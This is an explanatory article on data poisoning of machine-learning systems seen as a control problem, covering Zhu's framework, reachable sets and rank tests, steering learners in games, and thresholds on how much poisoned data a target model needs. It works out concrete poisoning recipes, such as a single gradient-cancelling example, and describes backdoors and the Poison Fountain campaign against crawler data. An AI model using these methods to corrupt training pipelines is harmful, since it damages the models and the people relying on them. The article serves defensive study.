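# Limiting an attacker's control over how a learning system updates

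## Training as a system an attacker can steer

Programmers write the procedure a machine-learning system uses to learn, but its behaviour comes mostly from the examples it is trained on, so anyone who supplies some of those examples has some influence over the result. Data poisoning means supplying or altering training data in order to steer a learning system. According to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning published by the US standards agency (NIST, 2025), the first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and misled a program that learned to recognise computer worms.

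The obvious defence is to find the bad examples and remove them. In *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Zhu (2018) instead applied control theory, the mathematics of steering a system through its inputs, as an autopilot steers an aircraft through its rudder and flaps. He treated training as a system that the attacker steers, and suggested in passing that a general defence might be to make the attacker's controls less effective. How useful this suggestion is depends on how learning systems update, so it is best to begin with a single update.

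### One step of learning

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. A large language model has billions of them. The smallest possible model has one: it predicts a quantity y by multiplying a known quantity x by a parameter w. Training also needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is, the loss. A common choice is half the squared error, ½(wx − y)². The gradient of the loss is the rate at which it rises as w rises, in this case (wx − y)x, and gradient descent moves w a little way in the opposite direction:

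new w = w − η(wx − y)x

The learning rate η sets the size of the move. Suppose w is 2, η is 0.1, and an example has x = 1 and y = 3. The model predicts 2, which is 1 too low, so the update moves w to 2.1. Models with billions of parameters train in much the same way, except that the gradient has one entry per parameter and each step usually averages over a batch of examples.

Suppose an attacker wants w to be 5, and x is 1 in every example. A single example with y = 32 is enough, because the prediction is 30 too low and a tenth of 30 is 3, so w moves from 2 to 5. If the program rejects any y above 10, the attacker can no longer do this with one example but can still do it with five. Four with y = 10 take w to 2.8, 3.52, 4.17 and 4.75, and a fifth with y at about 7.24 takes it to 5. Honest examples arriving in between would move w back, so the attacker would need more. But the attacker can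 no longer push w past 10, however many examples they send.

### The attacker as controller

Control theory describes a system by its state, by the inputs that someone can apply to it, and by a rule that turns the current state and input into the next state:

wₜ₊₁ = f(wₜ, uₜ)

In Zhu's mapping, the system is the learner, which can be anything whose parameters change in response to data. Its state w is the current model, the input u is a training example, and the update rule f is the learning algorithm, which for gradient descent is the equation above. The state must also include anything else the next update depends on. One of Zhu's examples is a program that repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the reward each choice brings. For each option, it keeps a running average of the reward and a count of the times it has tried that option. Both belong to the state, because an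 extra unit of reward shifts an average over three trials far more than an average over three thousand. In this example, the attacker's input is an amount added to the reward before the program receives it.

The attacker's aims go into the mapping as costs. A running cost, which the attacker pays at every step, stands for effort and for the risk of getting caught. It might measure how far each poisoned example departs from the clean one it replaces, or it might simply be 1 per example, for an attacker in a hurry. A terminal cost, which falls due at the end, measures how far the final model falls short of the intended harm. The attacker looks for the inputs that make the total as small as possible:

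g_T(w_T) + Σ gₜ(wₜ, uₜ)

Here gₜ is the running cost at step t, and g_T is the terminal cost after the last step, T. The attacker can choose only from the inputs available to them. In the toy example, these were first all values of y and then only those up to 10. Such a limit is called the attack budget, and it can apply to the number of poisoned examples, their share of the data or the size of each change.

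Zhu gives several versions of the terminal cost, which vary widely in strictness. In the strictest, the attacker wants one particular model and counts any other as failure. In a looser version, the attacker also accepts models close to the target. In another, the attacker accepts any model that classifies a single future item, such as one loan application, as they wish. This goal is easier to reach because a great many models may satisfy it.

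The number of steps in an attack depends on the learner. A batch learner trains on a fixed data set. Zhu's example is the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest margin it can find. The whole training set is one input and the fitted model is the next state, so the attack takes one step. Choosing that input is still hard, because the attacker can judge a candidate data set only by working out what model the learner would fit to it. This puts one optimisation problem inside another. Control theorists have paid little attention to one-step problems, and Zhu concedes that there may be few methods to borrow.

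An online learner keeps updating as data arrive, often while people are using it, and poisoning it is an ordinary control problem with many steps. The order of the data now matters, and so does knowing the learner's current state. In the toy example, the last value, 7.24, was right only because w was 4.75 when it arrived. Batch and online poisoning differ in how many moves the attacker can make, not in how many gradient steps the learner takes. Training a large language model takes a great many gradient steps, but someone who planted a web page before the developers collected their data has made a single move and cannot adjust it.

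All this assumes that the attacker knows the update rule. For attackers who do not, Zhu points to methods that prepare for the worst case, and to reinforcement learning, in which the attacker probes the learner and learns by trial what works. Zhu also acknowledges that the mapping does not solve anything by itself, because the update rules of real learners are usually complicated and highly nonlinear, and the best attack may be very hard to compute. This difficulty helps defenders only a little, since an attacker seldom needs the best attack.

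In one line of a list of the control view's advantages, Zhu writes that a generic defence strategy may be to "limit the controllability the adversary has over the learner". Controllability has an exact meaning in control theory; roughly, it concerns which states the inputs can bring about. The paper gives no method for limiting it and no way to tell how far a defender has succeeded. The only defence it works through is adversarial training, where the defender steers the training by picking extra examples that make the finished model harder to fool.

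### What attackers want

Some attackers want to degrade a model's performance in general. NIST describes an early attack on spam filters, published in 2008, in which researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter that trained on these messages began to filter out legitimate mail. Such attacks are fairly easy to notice because the model gets worse at everything and its accuracy falls.

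A targeted attack tries to cause a few chosen errors without changing the rest of the model's behaviour. Zhu's attacker with the single loan application is an example. The usual accuracy scores will not show the attack, because a handful of wrong answers barely changes an average over thousands.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In BadNets, the first published backdoor attack, from 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choice. The classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class and handled other images normally. NIST notes that a backdoor attacker has to both poison the training data and put the trigger into an input when the model is in use. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, sorts attacks into the same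 kinds, under the names indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor.

Attacks on a finished model leave its parameters unchanged. For example, someone may change a few pixels of a photograph so that a trained classifier mistakes it for something else, or word a request so that a chatbot ignores its instructions. Limiting how a learner updates does not directly help against such attacks, because the model is not updating. Zhu also treats the photograph attack as a control problem, but there the state is the photograph, the input is the change to its pixels, and the update rule is addition.

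### Who can supply the data

The web gives attackers their biggest opportunity to influence the training of large language models. Developers train these models on crawled web pages, many of which contain text by people who do not own the site. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a stranger's comment could reach a training set. The researchers took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive from which many training sets derive, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They replaced real comments with planted text in the stored copies and ran the pages through one openly published preparation pipeline. The planted text survived conversion to plain text in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of what survived passed the quality filters. Together, these rates imply that planted comments could enter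 the training set through about 0.13% of all pages, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the training set used for comparison. The researchers posted nothing on live sites, so the estimate leaves out moderators and spam blockers, which would lower it.

Users also supply training data when a system learns from its conversations. The standard example is Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that was meant to pick up language from the people who talked to it. It picked up offensive statements, and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* lists Chinese and Korean chatbots that did the same.

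Some systems depend on outside contributors by design. In federated learning, many participants train one model together, and each sends the central server a proposed change to the parameters. A dishonest participant can send a false change directly, without poisoning any data. Services that collect malicious software let anyone submit a file, but antivirus tools then assign the label. Attackers are restricted because they can choose the file but have no control over its label, though researchers have built attacks that work within this restriction.

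Poison Fountain, a campaign against AI developers that came to public notice in January 2026, tries to poison training data through the web. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes its statement of purpose: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The campaign asks website owners to hide links to its material in their pages, where the crawlers that gather training data will follow them. The material includes computer code with logic errors and other bugs. Landymore also reports a claim, from one unnamed source, that the members work for major US AI companies. In the control view, the campaign is an attacker that wants general damage, has no particular target model, and cannot see the state of any learner the material might reach.

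Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined the service's output in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, which dates the release to December 2025. The service generates new text or code for every request. The researchers collected 2,000 responses in August 2026 and checked 322 by hand, of which 68% had at least one defect. One sample was tidy code with two branches swapped, and another was a baseball report about the Fort Worth Astros, a team that does not exist. Common Crawl had stored 14 documents from the feed in the first half of 2026. The researchers did not train a model on the material, so it is unknown whether it has damaged one.

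The number of people behind the campaign is also unclear. TechRadar's August 2026 article *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing online movement. Zhang and colleagues went through posts in 25 Reddit communities and identified 3,312 actions against AI, 151 of which involved data poisoning. The developer had written more than half of the posts in the campaign's own forum.

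### Detecting an attack and limiting its influence

NIST separates defences that clean the training data from defences that change the training algorithm. Cleaning relies on poisoned examples looking or acting differently from honest ones. One early method adds each example to the training set and drops it if the model's accuracy falls. Cleaning can work well against crude attacks and those that use a lot of data. It does worse when the attacker takes care to make the poisoned examples blend in, and Poison Fountain suggests that very little care may be enough. Zhang and colleagues ran its code through a public set of filters for code collections, and 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from the code-sharing site GitHub. The filters examine a program's form and do not check whether it does what it should.

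Zhu's proposal is one of the changes to the algorithm. A defender who limits influence does not need to know which examples are poisoned, because the limit applies to all of them. If the toy learner never lets one example move w by more than 0.5, the example with y = 32 moves w only from 2 to 2.5, whoever sent it. The limit reduces the effect of a true but surprising value of 32 by the same amount, so the learner also adapts more slowly to real changes in the world.

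A cap on each step also gives only partial protection, because it doesn't limit how far w can move over many steps. The attacker now needs six examples instead of one to bring w to 5, but can still bring it to 500 with enough examples. The earlier rule, which rejected any y above 10, allowed larger single steps but kept w from ever passing 10.

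## Controllability: which models an attacker can force on a learner

The reachable set contains all the states an attacker can bring about from a given start. It depends on which inputs the attacker may use and how many steps they get. Capping the size of each step affects this set differently from capping the labels.

The toy learner's reachable set is easy to work out. Suppose that x is 1 in every example, η is 0.1, w starts at 2, and the program rejects any label y below 0 or above 10. The update then simplifies to

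new w = 0.9w + 0.1y

With one example, the attacker can move w to any value from 1.8 to 2.8, and with two, to any value from 1.62 to 3.52. With no limit on the number of examples, the attacker can reach any value strictly between 0 and 10.

A system is controllable, or globally controllable, if its inputs can take it from any state to any other. The toy learner is controllable over the interval between 0 and 10, but not over all numbers, because it cannot reach any number above 10 from 2. Anyone who claims that a learner is controllable therefore has to say which states the claim covers.

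### From nearby states to all states

Global controllability is hard to check directly because it concerns every pair of states. Local controllability, as defined by Boscain, Cannarsa and colleagues (2021), requires only that a system's inputs can take it from any state to every state in some small region around that state. In *Local controllability does imply global controllability*, they proved that a locally controllable system is also globally controllable if it changes smoothly in continuous time and its states form one connected piece.

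If a system is locally controllable at every state and its state space is connected, an attacker can move it from any state to any other. This requires proof because local control could fail to extend across the whole space in two ways. An attacker could move the learner through a series of nearby states, but the reachable regions might shrink along the way, so that the steps get shorter and the learner never reaches the target. Reachability can also run in one direction only, so an attacker who can push a learner into a nearby state may be unable to bring it back. The proof shows that neither problem can arise if local controllability holds everywhere. Whenever some inputs can take such a system from one state to another, other inputs can take it back. The states therefore fall into groups whose members can all reach one another, and a connected space can contain only one such group.

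The converse also holds, because an attacker who can move the learner from any state to any other can also move it to any neighbouring state. So a learner of this kind is uncontrollable exactly when there is at least one state from which the attacker cannot reach some of the neighbouring states. This is a very weak requirement for a defence, because that state may be far from any model an attacker would want.

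Most learners update in separate steps. *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control* (Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2024) adapts the yes-or-no definition of controllability to them and adds a number, ρ, that measures how fast an attacker can move the state. In the strong version, one input can move the state to any point within a fixed distance ρ. In the weak version, one input need only reach points within ρ times the state's distance from the edge of the allowed region. The toy learner with labels between 0 and 10 fits the weak version with ρ = 0.1. At w = 5, which is 5 from either edge, one example can move w by up to 0.5 in either direction. At w = 9.9, one example can raise it by only 0.01.

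### The rank test

Linear systems have an exact and simple test. In a linear system, the state is a list of n numbers, and each update multiplies it by a fixed matrix A and adds the input multiplied by another fixed matrix B:

wₜ₊₁ = Awₜ + Buₜ

B determines the directions in which an input pushes the state, and A determines what later updates do to that push. Suppose the state starts at zero. The latest input contributes Bu, the input before it has gone through one more update and contributes ABu, the one before that contributes A²Bu, and so on. The reachable states are therefore the combinations of the columns of

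C = [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

The system is controllable if and only if C has rank n, meaning that its columns include n independent directions. The list can stop at Aⁿ⁻¹B because higher powers of A add no new directions. It follows that if there is no limit on the size of the inputs, they can reach any reachable state within n steps (Lall, *Controllability and state transfer*, Stanford lecture notes). The test is named after Rudolf Kalman, whose *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963) gave it for continuous time, where the matrix has the same form.

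Kalman also explained that when a system fails the test, one can choose coordinates that split the state into two parts, where neither the inputs nor the first part affects the second. In one of Lall's examples, a spring and a damper join two equal masses, and the only input is a tension between them. The tension can change the distance between the masses, but it always acts on both equally and in opposite directions, so the centre of mass stays where it is.

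The same thing happens to a learner when the attacker controls only the labels. Take a model with two parameters, w = (w₁, w₂), which predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂). The attacker can choose the label y of one repeated input, x = (0.6, 0.8). Because x is fixed, gradient descent is linear in w and y. Every update moves w along x, so B and AB are parallel and C has rank 1 instead of 2. Starting from (0, 0), the attacker can move w only along the line through (0, 0) and (3, 4).

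The failed test also shows which predictions are safe. The prediction for (4, −3) stays at 0 whatever labels the attacker supplies, because that input is at right angles to x. The attacker can change the prediction for (1, 0). If these inputs described two loan applicants, the attacker could get the second approved but could not change the decision on the first.

This protection can disappear when the system also trains on honest examples. Suppose an honest example with input (1, 0) and label 0 follows every poisoned one. The honest example shrinks w₁ by a tenth and leaves w₂ unchanged, which turns the attacker's previous push slightly away from the line. The attacker's next push still points along x, so the attacker can now combine two independent directions. For the cycle of one poisoned and one honest example, C has rank 2, and the attacker can reach every model by changing only the labels.

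Some models are much harder to reach than others, though. In two cycles, the attacker can bring w to (3, 4) with labels of about −56 and 100. Bringing it to (4, −3), which is equally far from the start, takes labels of about −1,116 and 971. Lall's notes measure this difficulty by the minimum energy, the smallest sum of squared inputs that will reach a given state. The minimum energy for (4, −3) is about 170 times that for (3, 4). Giving the attacker more steps can lower the minimum energy but never raise it.

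### One example or fifty thousand

If the attacker can choose the inputs as well as the labels, the learner is no longer linear, because the update multiplies w by x. The rank test does not apply directly, but this model is small enough that we can work out the answer by hand. Suppose w starts at (0, 0), the target is (3, 4), and η is 0.1.

An attacker with unrestricted data needs only one example. The attacker sends the input (0.6, 0.8) with the label 50. The model predicts 0, which is 50 too low, so w moves a tenth of 50, or 5 units, in the direction of the input and reaches (3, 4). The same method works for any start and any target.

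A large amount of honest data does not protect a learner if the poisoned example can be of any size. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) proves that a single poisoner can impose any model on undefended linear regression or logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no classification. Training on a fixed data set settles where the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. The attacker calculates the sum of the honest gradients at the target model and supplies one example whose gradient there cancels that sum.

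In the one-parameter model, suppose there are 1,000 honest examples with x = 1 and y = 3, and the attacker wants w to be 5. At w = 5, each honest example has a gradient of 2, for a total of 2,000. One poisoned example with x = 2,000 and y = 10,001 has a gradient of −2,000, which cancels that total, so training settles at exactly 5. A range check would reject such an example. *The poison of dimensionality* points out that bounding the inputs takes this control away from a single poisoner. In linear regression, the labels need a bound too, because a huge label can have the same effect as a huge input.

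In the two-parameter example, suppose that labels must lie between −1 and 1, and that every input has length 1 and points towards the target, (3, 4). Each example can then close at most a tenth of the gap between the current prediction and 1. The model moves towards (0.6, 0.8) but never passes it. The target is five times as far from the origin, so the attacker cannot reach it with any number of examples.

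Smaller inputs make the target (3, 4) reachable again. If the inputs have length 0.1 and the same direction, the model's prediction at the target is only 0.5, so a label of 1 still pulls w outwards. The attacker could move w almost twice as far. But the steps are small, with the first only 0.01 long, so reaching the target takes about 693 examples. A defender who shrank all the inputs to weaken the attacker would slow the attack but also let it reach the target.

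The barrier also depends on the inputs pointing straight at the target. *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching* (Lessard, Zhang and Zhu, 2018) studies the same kind of learner, with labels and inputs of limited size, but lets the inputs point in any direction. Its equations imply that an attacker here could increase the squared length of w by about 0.05 per example, bringing w to (3, 4) after roughly 500 examples.

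The attacker keeps the model's prediction at about half the largest allowed label. As w grows, they can do this by shortening the inputs, or by keeping them at full length and turning them partly sideways, alternating between left and right so that the sideways movements cancel. Requiring every input to have length exactly 1 would therefore not protect the target if the attacker could choose the direction.

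An attacker can reach any model under these limits, but the number of examples grows with the square of the distance, so a target at (30, 40), ten times as far away, would take about 50,000. The number also depends on how the attacker chooses the examples. With η at 0.01, Lessard and colleagues looked for short sequences that take w from (0, 2.5) to (1, 0), and the shortest they found had 153 examples. An attacker who always chose the example that brought w closest to the target needed 241, because this strategy leads to a region where each further step makes little progress. A defender who tests only this obvious strategy will overestimate how many examples a good attack needs.

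A learner counts as controllable whether an attacker needs one absurd example or 50,000 plausible ones to reach a distant target, so controllability without a budget is a poor measure of security. Taken literally, Zhu's advice to limit an attacker's controllability would be satisfied if a single model were unreachable. It is more useful to consider the set of models an attacker can reach within a stated budget. An attack can succeed if this set contains even one model that does what the attacker wants. For large models, researchers can at best compute an outer bound on the set.

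### An exact test for learners in games

Games naturally limit an attacker's inputs. In *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games*, Zhang, Du and Dong (2026) asked when a player can steer an opponent that learns from experience. The player can influence the learner only by how they play, not by changing the payoffs or supplying false data. The researchers mention automated pricing as a possible application, where a seller might steer competitors' pricing programs towards prices that suit the seller.

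In the basic case, the learner has n actions, the other player has m, and a payoff matrix A lists what the learner earns for each combination. Both players use mixed strategies, which are lists of probabilities for their actions. In control theory terms, the learner's mixed strategy is the state and the other player's is the input. The input is bounded because probabilities cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

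The learner uses follow the regularized leader. It keeps a running total of what each action would have earned, then plays the mixed strategy that does best on these totals after subtracting a penalty, called the regularizer, that discourages putting all the probability on one action. With one common penalty, the probability of each action is proportional to e raised to the power of its total. Methods in this family are popular partly because they guarantee that, in the long run, the learner earns on average almost as much as the best single action would have earned. This guarantee doesn't protect against steering, because the method treats the payoffs as given and ignores how the learner's own behaviour affects the other player.

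If every total rises by the same amount, the learner's strategy stays the same. We can therefore subtract each column's average from its entries in the payoff matrix without affecting the strategy. The result is the projected payoff matrix. The totals, measured relative to their average, always sum to zero, so they can vary in only n − 1 independent directions. Each action the other player takes adds the corresponding column of the projected matrix to these relative totals.

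Zhang, Du and Dong proved that the other player can steer the learner from any interior strategy (one that gives every action positive probability) to any other if and only if two conditions hold.

- **Indifference:** the other player has a fully mixed strategy, one that uses all their actions, against which all of the learner's actions earn the same.
- **Rank:** the projected payoff matrix has rank n − 1.

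The rank condition is necessary for the same reason as in Kalman's test. If the columns span fewer than n − 1 dimensions, the relative totals stay within a flat slice of the state space, whatever the other player does.

The indifference condition is necessary because the other player must be able to undo every push. When the other player's strategy makes the learner indifferent, the pushes cancel and the learner's strategy stays still. Since the other player's strategy uses every action, they can play any action slightly more or less often, and so push in opposite directions. Without such a strategy, every available push lies on or to one side of some plane. A certain combination of the relative totals can then never fall, so the learner cannot be moved to any state where it is lower. If both conditions hold, small pushes are available in all directions. The learner is then locally controllable,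 which implies global controllability by the theorem of Boscain and colleagues.

### Rock-Paper-Scissors and the Prisoner's Dilemma

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the learner's payoffs are as follows:

| Learner plays | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Each column already averages zero, so projection leaves the matrix unchanged. Its rank is 2, which equals n − 1. An opponent who plays each action a third of the time makes the learner indifferent. Both conditions hold, so the learner is controllable.

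Suppose the learner starts with equal totals and uses the exponential rule. The opponent plays rock a third of the time and scissors two thirds of the time, for three units of time. The learner's totals are then 2 for rock and −1 each for paper and scissors, and it plays rock with probability about 91%. If the opponent now switches to playing each move a third of the time, the learner's totals and probabilities stay the same. If the opponent then plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds, again for three units, the learner returns to equal totals.

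Changing one payoff is enough to break controllability. Zhang, Du and Dong raise the learner's payoff for scissors against scissors from 0 to 3. The rank is still 2, but the only opponent strategy that makes the learner indifferent is now two thirds rock and one third scissors. The indifference condition fails because this strategy never uses paper. Rock now earns exactly the average of the three actions against rock and against scissors, and less than the average against paper. An opponent can therefore lower rock's relative total but never raise it. If the learner starts with equal totals and uses the exponential rule, no opponent can get it to play rock more than a third of the time.

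The Prisoner's Dilemma fails the test more plainly. Each player can cooperate or defect. In a typical version, the learner earns 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 5 if only the other player cooperates, and 0 if only the learner does. With two actions, the rank needs to be 1, and it is. But defecting earns the learner 2 more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 1 more if the other player defects. No mixture of the other player's actions can make the learner indifferent, so the learner is not controllable.

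The other player can still speed up or slow down this learner's move towards defection, but cannot reverse it. Defection's lead grows by between 1 and 2 per unit of time, whatever the other player does. If the learner starts with equal totals and uses the exponential rule, then after three units it will cooperate with a probability between 0.2% and 4.7%, and the other player decides where in that range. An attacker who wants the learner to defect therefore only has to wait. An uncontrollable learner can thus be completely exposed to an attacker who wants it to go where it is already heading.

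The example also shows a drawback of making a learner uncontrollable. Rock-Paper-Scissors players have to adapt because their best action depends on what the opponent does, which gives the opponent some control over them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the learner's best action is always the same, so the opponent cannot change the learner's direction, but the learner also cannot use the opponent's behaviour to help it choose.

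### Separate rounds and several learners

The theorem assumes that the learner updates in continuous time and that the steering player knows the payoffs. The test does not depend on the learner's penalty, but hitting an exact target does, because the penalty determines how totals turn into probabilities. The theorem also sets no time limit, so a reachable strategy may take very long to reach.

Brown and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions. Their learner updates in separate rounds by gradient descent, and the game may change from round to round. They require that the payoffs the steering player can produce for the learner surround zero in every direction, which combines indifference and full rank in one condition. Under this condition, the learner is strongly locally controllable. Over T rounds, its step size is proportional to 1/√T, so moving it from one strategy to a distant one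 takes on the order of √T rounds, or about 100 when T is 10,000.

In this version, the steering player sees a round's payoffs only after both sides have moved, so it has to plan with the previous round's payoffs. The resulting errors stay small if the game changes slowly, but the method loses its guarantee of good results if the game changes a lot between rounds.

With several learners, the steering player's single strategy acts on all of them at once, and no exact test for controllability is known. Zhang, Du and Dong give two sets of sufficient conditions for control, so a group of learners that meets neither may still be controllable. One set covers learners that move in a repeating cycle when the steering player uses all actions equally. In their example, two learners play matching pennies, a game in which one wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The cycle keeps returning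 the pair to its earlier state, so the steering player can undo an otherwise irreversible push by waiting.

The other set requires one fully mixed strategy that makes every learner indifferent at the same time, and a broader rank condition that also counts the directions a player can produce by alternating between pushes. In the same way, a car cannot move directly sideways, but a driver can shift it sideways by going forwards and backwards with the wheels turned. The example for this case has three learners with two actions each, and the steering player has only two independent ways to push them. The third learner's payoffs depend on what the other two do, so the steering player can move the third by leading the other two around a loop that returns them to their old strategies. A defender who counted only the attacker's independent inputs would wrongly conclude that one of the three learners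 was safe.

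## How much poisoned data a target model requires

For a learner that trains on a fixed data set, the attack budget is the amount of poisoned data. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) works out how much a target model requires. It calls a target "poisoning reachable" if some set of poisoned examples, added to the honest data in a given proportion, brings the gradient at the target to zero.

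### Cancelling the honest gradient

As in the single-example attack on linear regression, the gradients of the poisoned examples at the target must cancel the honest ones:

g_honest + ε g_poison = 0

Here g_honest and g_poison are the average gradients of the honest and poisoned examples at the target, and ε is the number of poisoned examples per honest example. An ε of 0.1 means 10 poisoned examples for every 100 honest ones, or about 9% of the combined data.

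Rearranging the equation shows that the poisoned examples must have an average gradient of −g_honest/ε. The attacker can achieve this only if −g_honest/ε lies in the set of available gradients, which contains every average gradient that permitted examples can have at the target. This set is convex because the attacker can mix any two groups of permitted examples in any proportion, which makes every point on the line segment between their average gradients available too.

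The required gradient points in the opposite direction to the honest gradient, and halving the amount of poison doubles its distance from zero. If the set of available gradients extends without limit in that direction, any amount of poison is enough. If the set is bounded in that direction, the attacker needs enough poison to bring the required gradient inside it. If the set does not contain zero, no training data can produce the target.

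In linear and logistic regression, a model with zero gradient fits the combined data best, so meeting the condition is enough. A neural network can have zero gradient at many parameter settings, and training may settle at one other than the target, so the condition is necessary but does not guarantee success.

### Linear regression has no minimum

If the data can take any value, the gradients in linear regression are unbounded. In the earlier one-parameter example, with 1,000 honest examples and a target of w = 5, the honest gradients add up to 2,000. A hundred poisoned examples with x = 1 and y = 25 have a gradient of −20 each, which cancels the total. Ten examples can do the same with y = 205, and a single one can with y = 2,005. A more extreme label can always make up for fewer examples, so any positive share of poison can produce any target.

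In a small simulation by Lu and colleagues, the attack produced the target model with every amount of poisoned data they tried, but when they used less, the poisoned points lay farther from the honest data.

Limiting the values that data can take sets a minimum on how many poisoned examples an attacker needs. If x must be 1 and the program rejects any y above 10, the gradient of a poisoned example at w = 5 can't go below −5. The attacker then needs at least 400 poisoned examples, or 40 for every 100 honest ones.

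### Logistic regression has a threshold

Logistic regression multiplies each input by its parameter, sums the results into a score s, and gives the answer "yes" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Labels can only be yes or no, so the attacker cannot use extreme labels. Extreme inputs do not make up for this, because the model learns very little from an example it already classifies correctly and confidently.

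To see how this produces a threshold, multiply each entry of an example's gradient by the target's corresponding parameter and add up the results. This sum, the component along the target, is the rate at which the loss rises as all the target's parameters grow in proportion. For a single example it equals

−t/(1 + eᵗ)

where t is the score if the label is yes and minus the score if the label is no. A positive t means that the target model classifies the example correctly. Usually the honest data have a positive component at the target, so training on them would shrink the parameters, and the attacker needs examples with a negative one.

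Larger inputs increase t, but they increase eᵗ much faster. The component is about −0.05 at t = 0.1, and it is weaker again, at about −0.03, by t = 5. The lowest possible value is about −0.278, at t = 1.28, where the target model gives the example's label a probability of 78%. No poisoned example can offset more than this, so the set of available gradients has an edge, and the minimum amount of poison is

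ε = (component of the honest gradient along the target) / 0.278

Suppose the honest component is 0.05. Dividing by 0.278 gives 0.18, so the attacker needs about 18 poisoned examples for every 100 honest ones to produce the target, however extreme the inputs. If the inputs can take any value, this number is also sufficient, and the poisoned examples can all be copies of a single one. Its label is yes, and its input points in the direction of the honest gradient, with the length that makes t equal 1.28. Restricting the inputs can only raise this minimum.

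*The poison of dimensionality* describes an attack in which one example can make logistic regression learn any model. The threshold often rules out this attack when labels are yes-or-no, but the attack can still work if the label may be any number. There is also no threshold if the honest component is zero or negative. The attacker then needs to shrink the parameters or keep their overall size the same, and a mislabelled example with a huge input can shrink them with almost unlimited force.

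The threshold is a ratio of poisoned to honest data, so doubling the honest data doubles the poison required. Some attacks on language models, however, need roughly the same number of poisoned documents however much honest data there is.

### How well the threshold predicts attacks

Lu and colleagues tested their prediction with an attack called Gradient Canceling. It copies honest examples and adjusts the copies' inputs, but not their labels, until the combined gradient at the target is as close to zero as possible. The researchers then retrained the learner from scratch on both the honest and poisoned data.

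The clearest test used logistic regression on 200 points with two inputs each, and the target models misclassified every point. The attack brought accuracy from 100% to zero only when the amount of poison reached the predicted threshold. Results were similar for data with ten inputs and for images of handwritten 1s and 7s, although the prediction became less exact as the number of inputs grew. The researchers think this is mainly because suitable poison is harder to find when there are more inputs.

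They also tested larger learners on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes). The learners included residual networks, a common many-layered design for image recognition. The researchers made target models by directly altering a trained model's parameters so that its accuracy fell, then checked whether poisoning could do the same damage. The table gives the amount of poison per 100 honest examples and the fall in accuracy in percentage points.

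| Learner and data | Clean accuracy | Predicted threshold | Fall when parameters altered directly | Fall with poison at threshold | Fall with 3 per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.4% | 115 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 23.0 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 98.0% | 248 | 20.0 | 19.1 | 6.1 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.1% | 98 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 9.6 |
| 18-layer residual network, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 129 | 21.7 | 20.0 | 13.7 |
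| 34-layer residual network, TinyImageNet | 66.7% | 108 | 24.8 | 22.8 | 13.2 |

At the threshold, poisoning did almost as much damage as altering the parameters directly. In further tests on MNIST with less poison than the threshold, the attack could not bring the combined gradient to zero. Those tests covered only one attack, and the thresholds in the table are not proved minimums. They use the constant 0.278, which comes from the two-class case. The proved minimum is about a quarter of the threshold for ten classes and an eleventh for 200, or between 25 and 63 per 100 for the MNIST targets. The researchers used the higher figures because those predicted the results better.

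Gradient Canceling also did much more damage than earlier attacks. With 3 poisoned examples per 100, one of the strongest previous attacks lowered the accuracy of these learners by only 1 to 6 points. Its weak results came at least partly from poor optimisation, so a defender who relied on them would have underestimated how much damage poisoning can do.

The poisoned images in these tests could have pixel values outside the range of the honest images. When the researchers clipped the values to that range, 10 poisoned images per 100 honest ones lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 26.8 points instead of 63.8. Raising the number of poisoned images to 100 per 100 honest ones lowered accuracy by only 29.0 points. Clipping had reduced the set of gradients that the poisoned images could produce, and adding more of them did little to compensate.

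### An exact target costs more than the harm

Three poisoned examples per 100 lowered the learners' accuracy by 6 to 23 points, even though that amount is far below every threshold in the table. Each threshold applies to one exact set of parameters, and an attacker can usually do similar harm with many other sets.

An example from Lu and colleagues shows that an attacker may gain little by producing an exact target model. Three honest examples have the inputs −1, 0 and 1 and the labels yes, no and yes. The logistic model that fits them best ignores the input and gives yes a probability of two thirds. Doubling its parameters raises this probability to 80%, but both models always decide yes. To produce the doubled model exactly, the attacker must add two yes examples, so that four out of five labels are yes. That is 67 poisoned examples per 100 honest ones.

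For the same reason, a less confident target model requires less poisoned data. When the researchers halved the parameters of their MNIST targets, accuracy stayed the same, but the threshold fell from 115 to 54 per 100 for logistic regression and from 98 to 42 per 100 for the convolutional network.

Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, had already derived the constant 0.278 for a related problem. They asked how many examples a teacher must give a learner that has no other data but penalizes large parameters. The penalty pulls the parameters towards zero, much as the honest data do in the poisoning problem. With a penalty of half the squared length of w, teaching logistic regression the exact model (3, 4) takes 90 examples, while teaching it a model that makes all the same yes-or-no decisions takes one.

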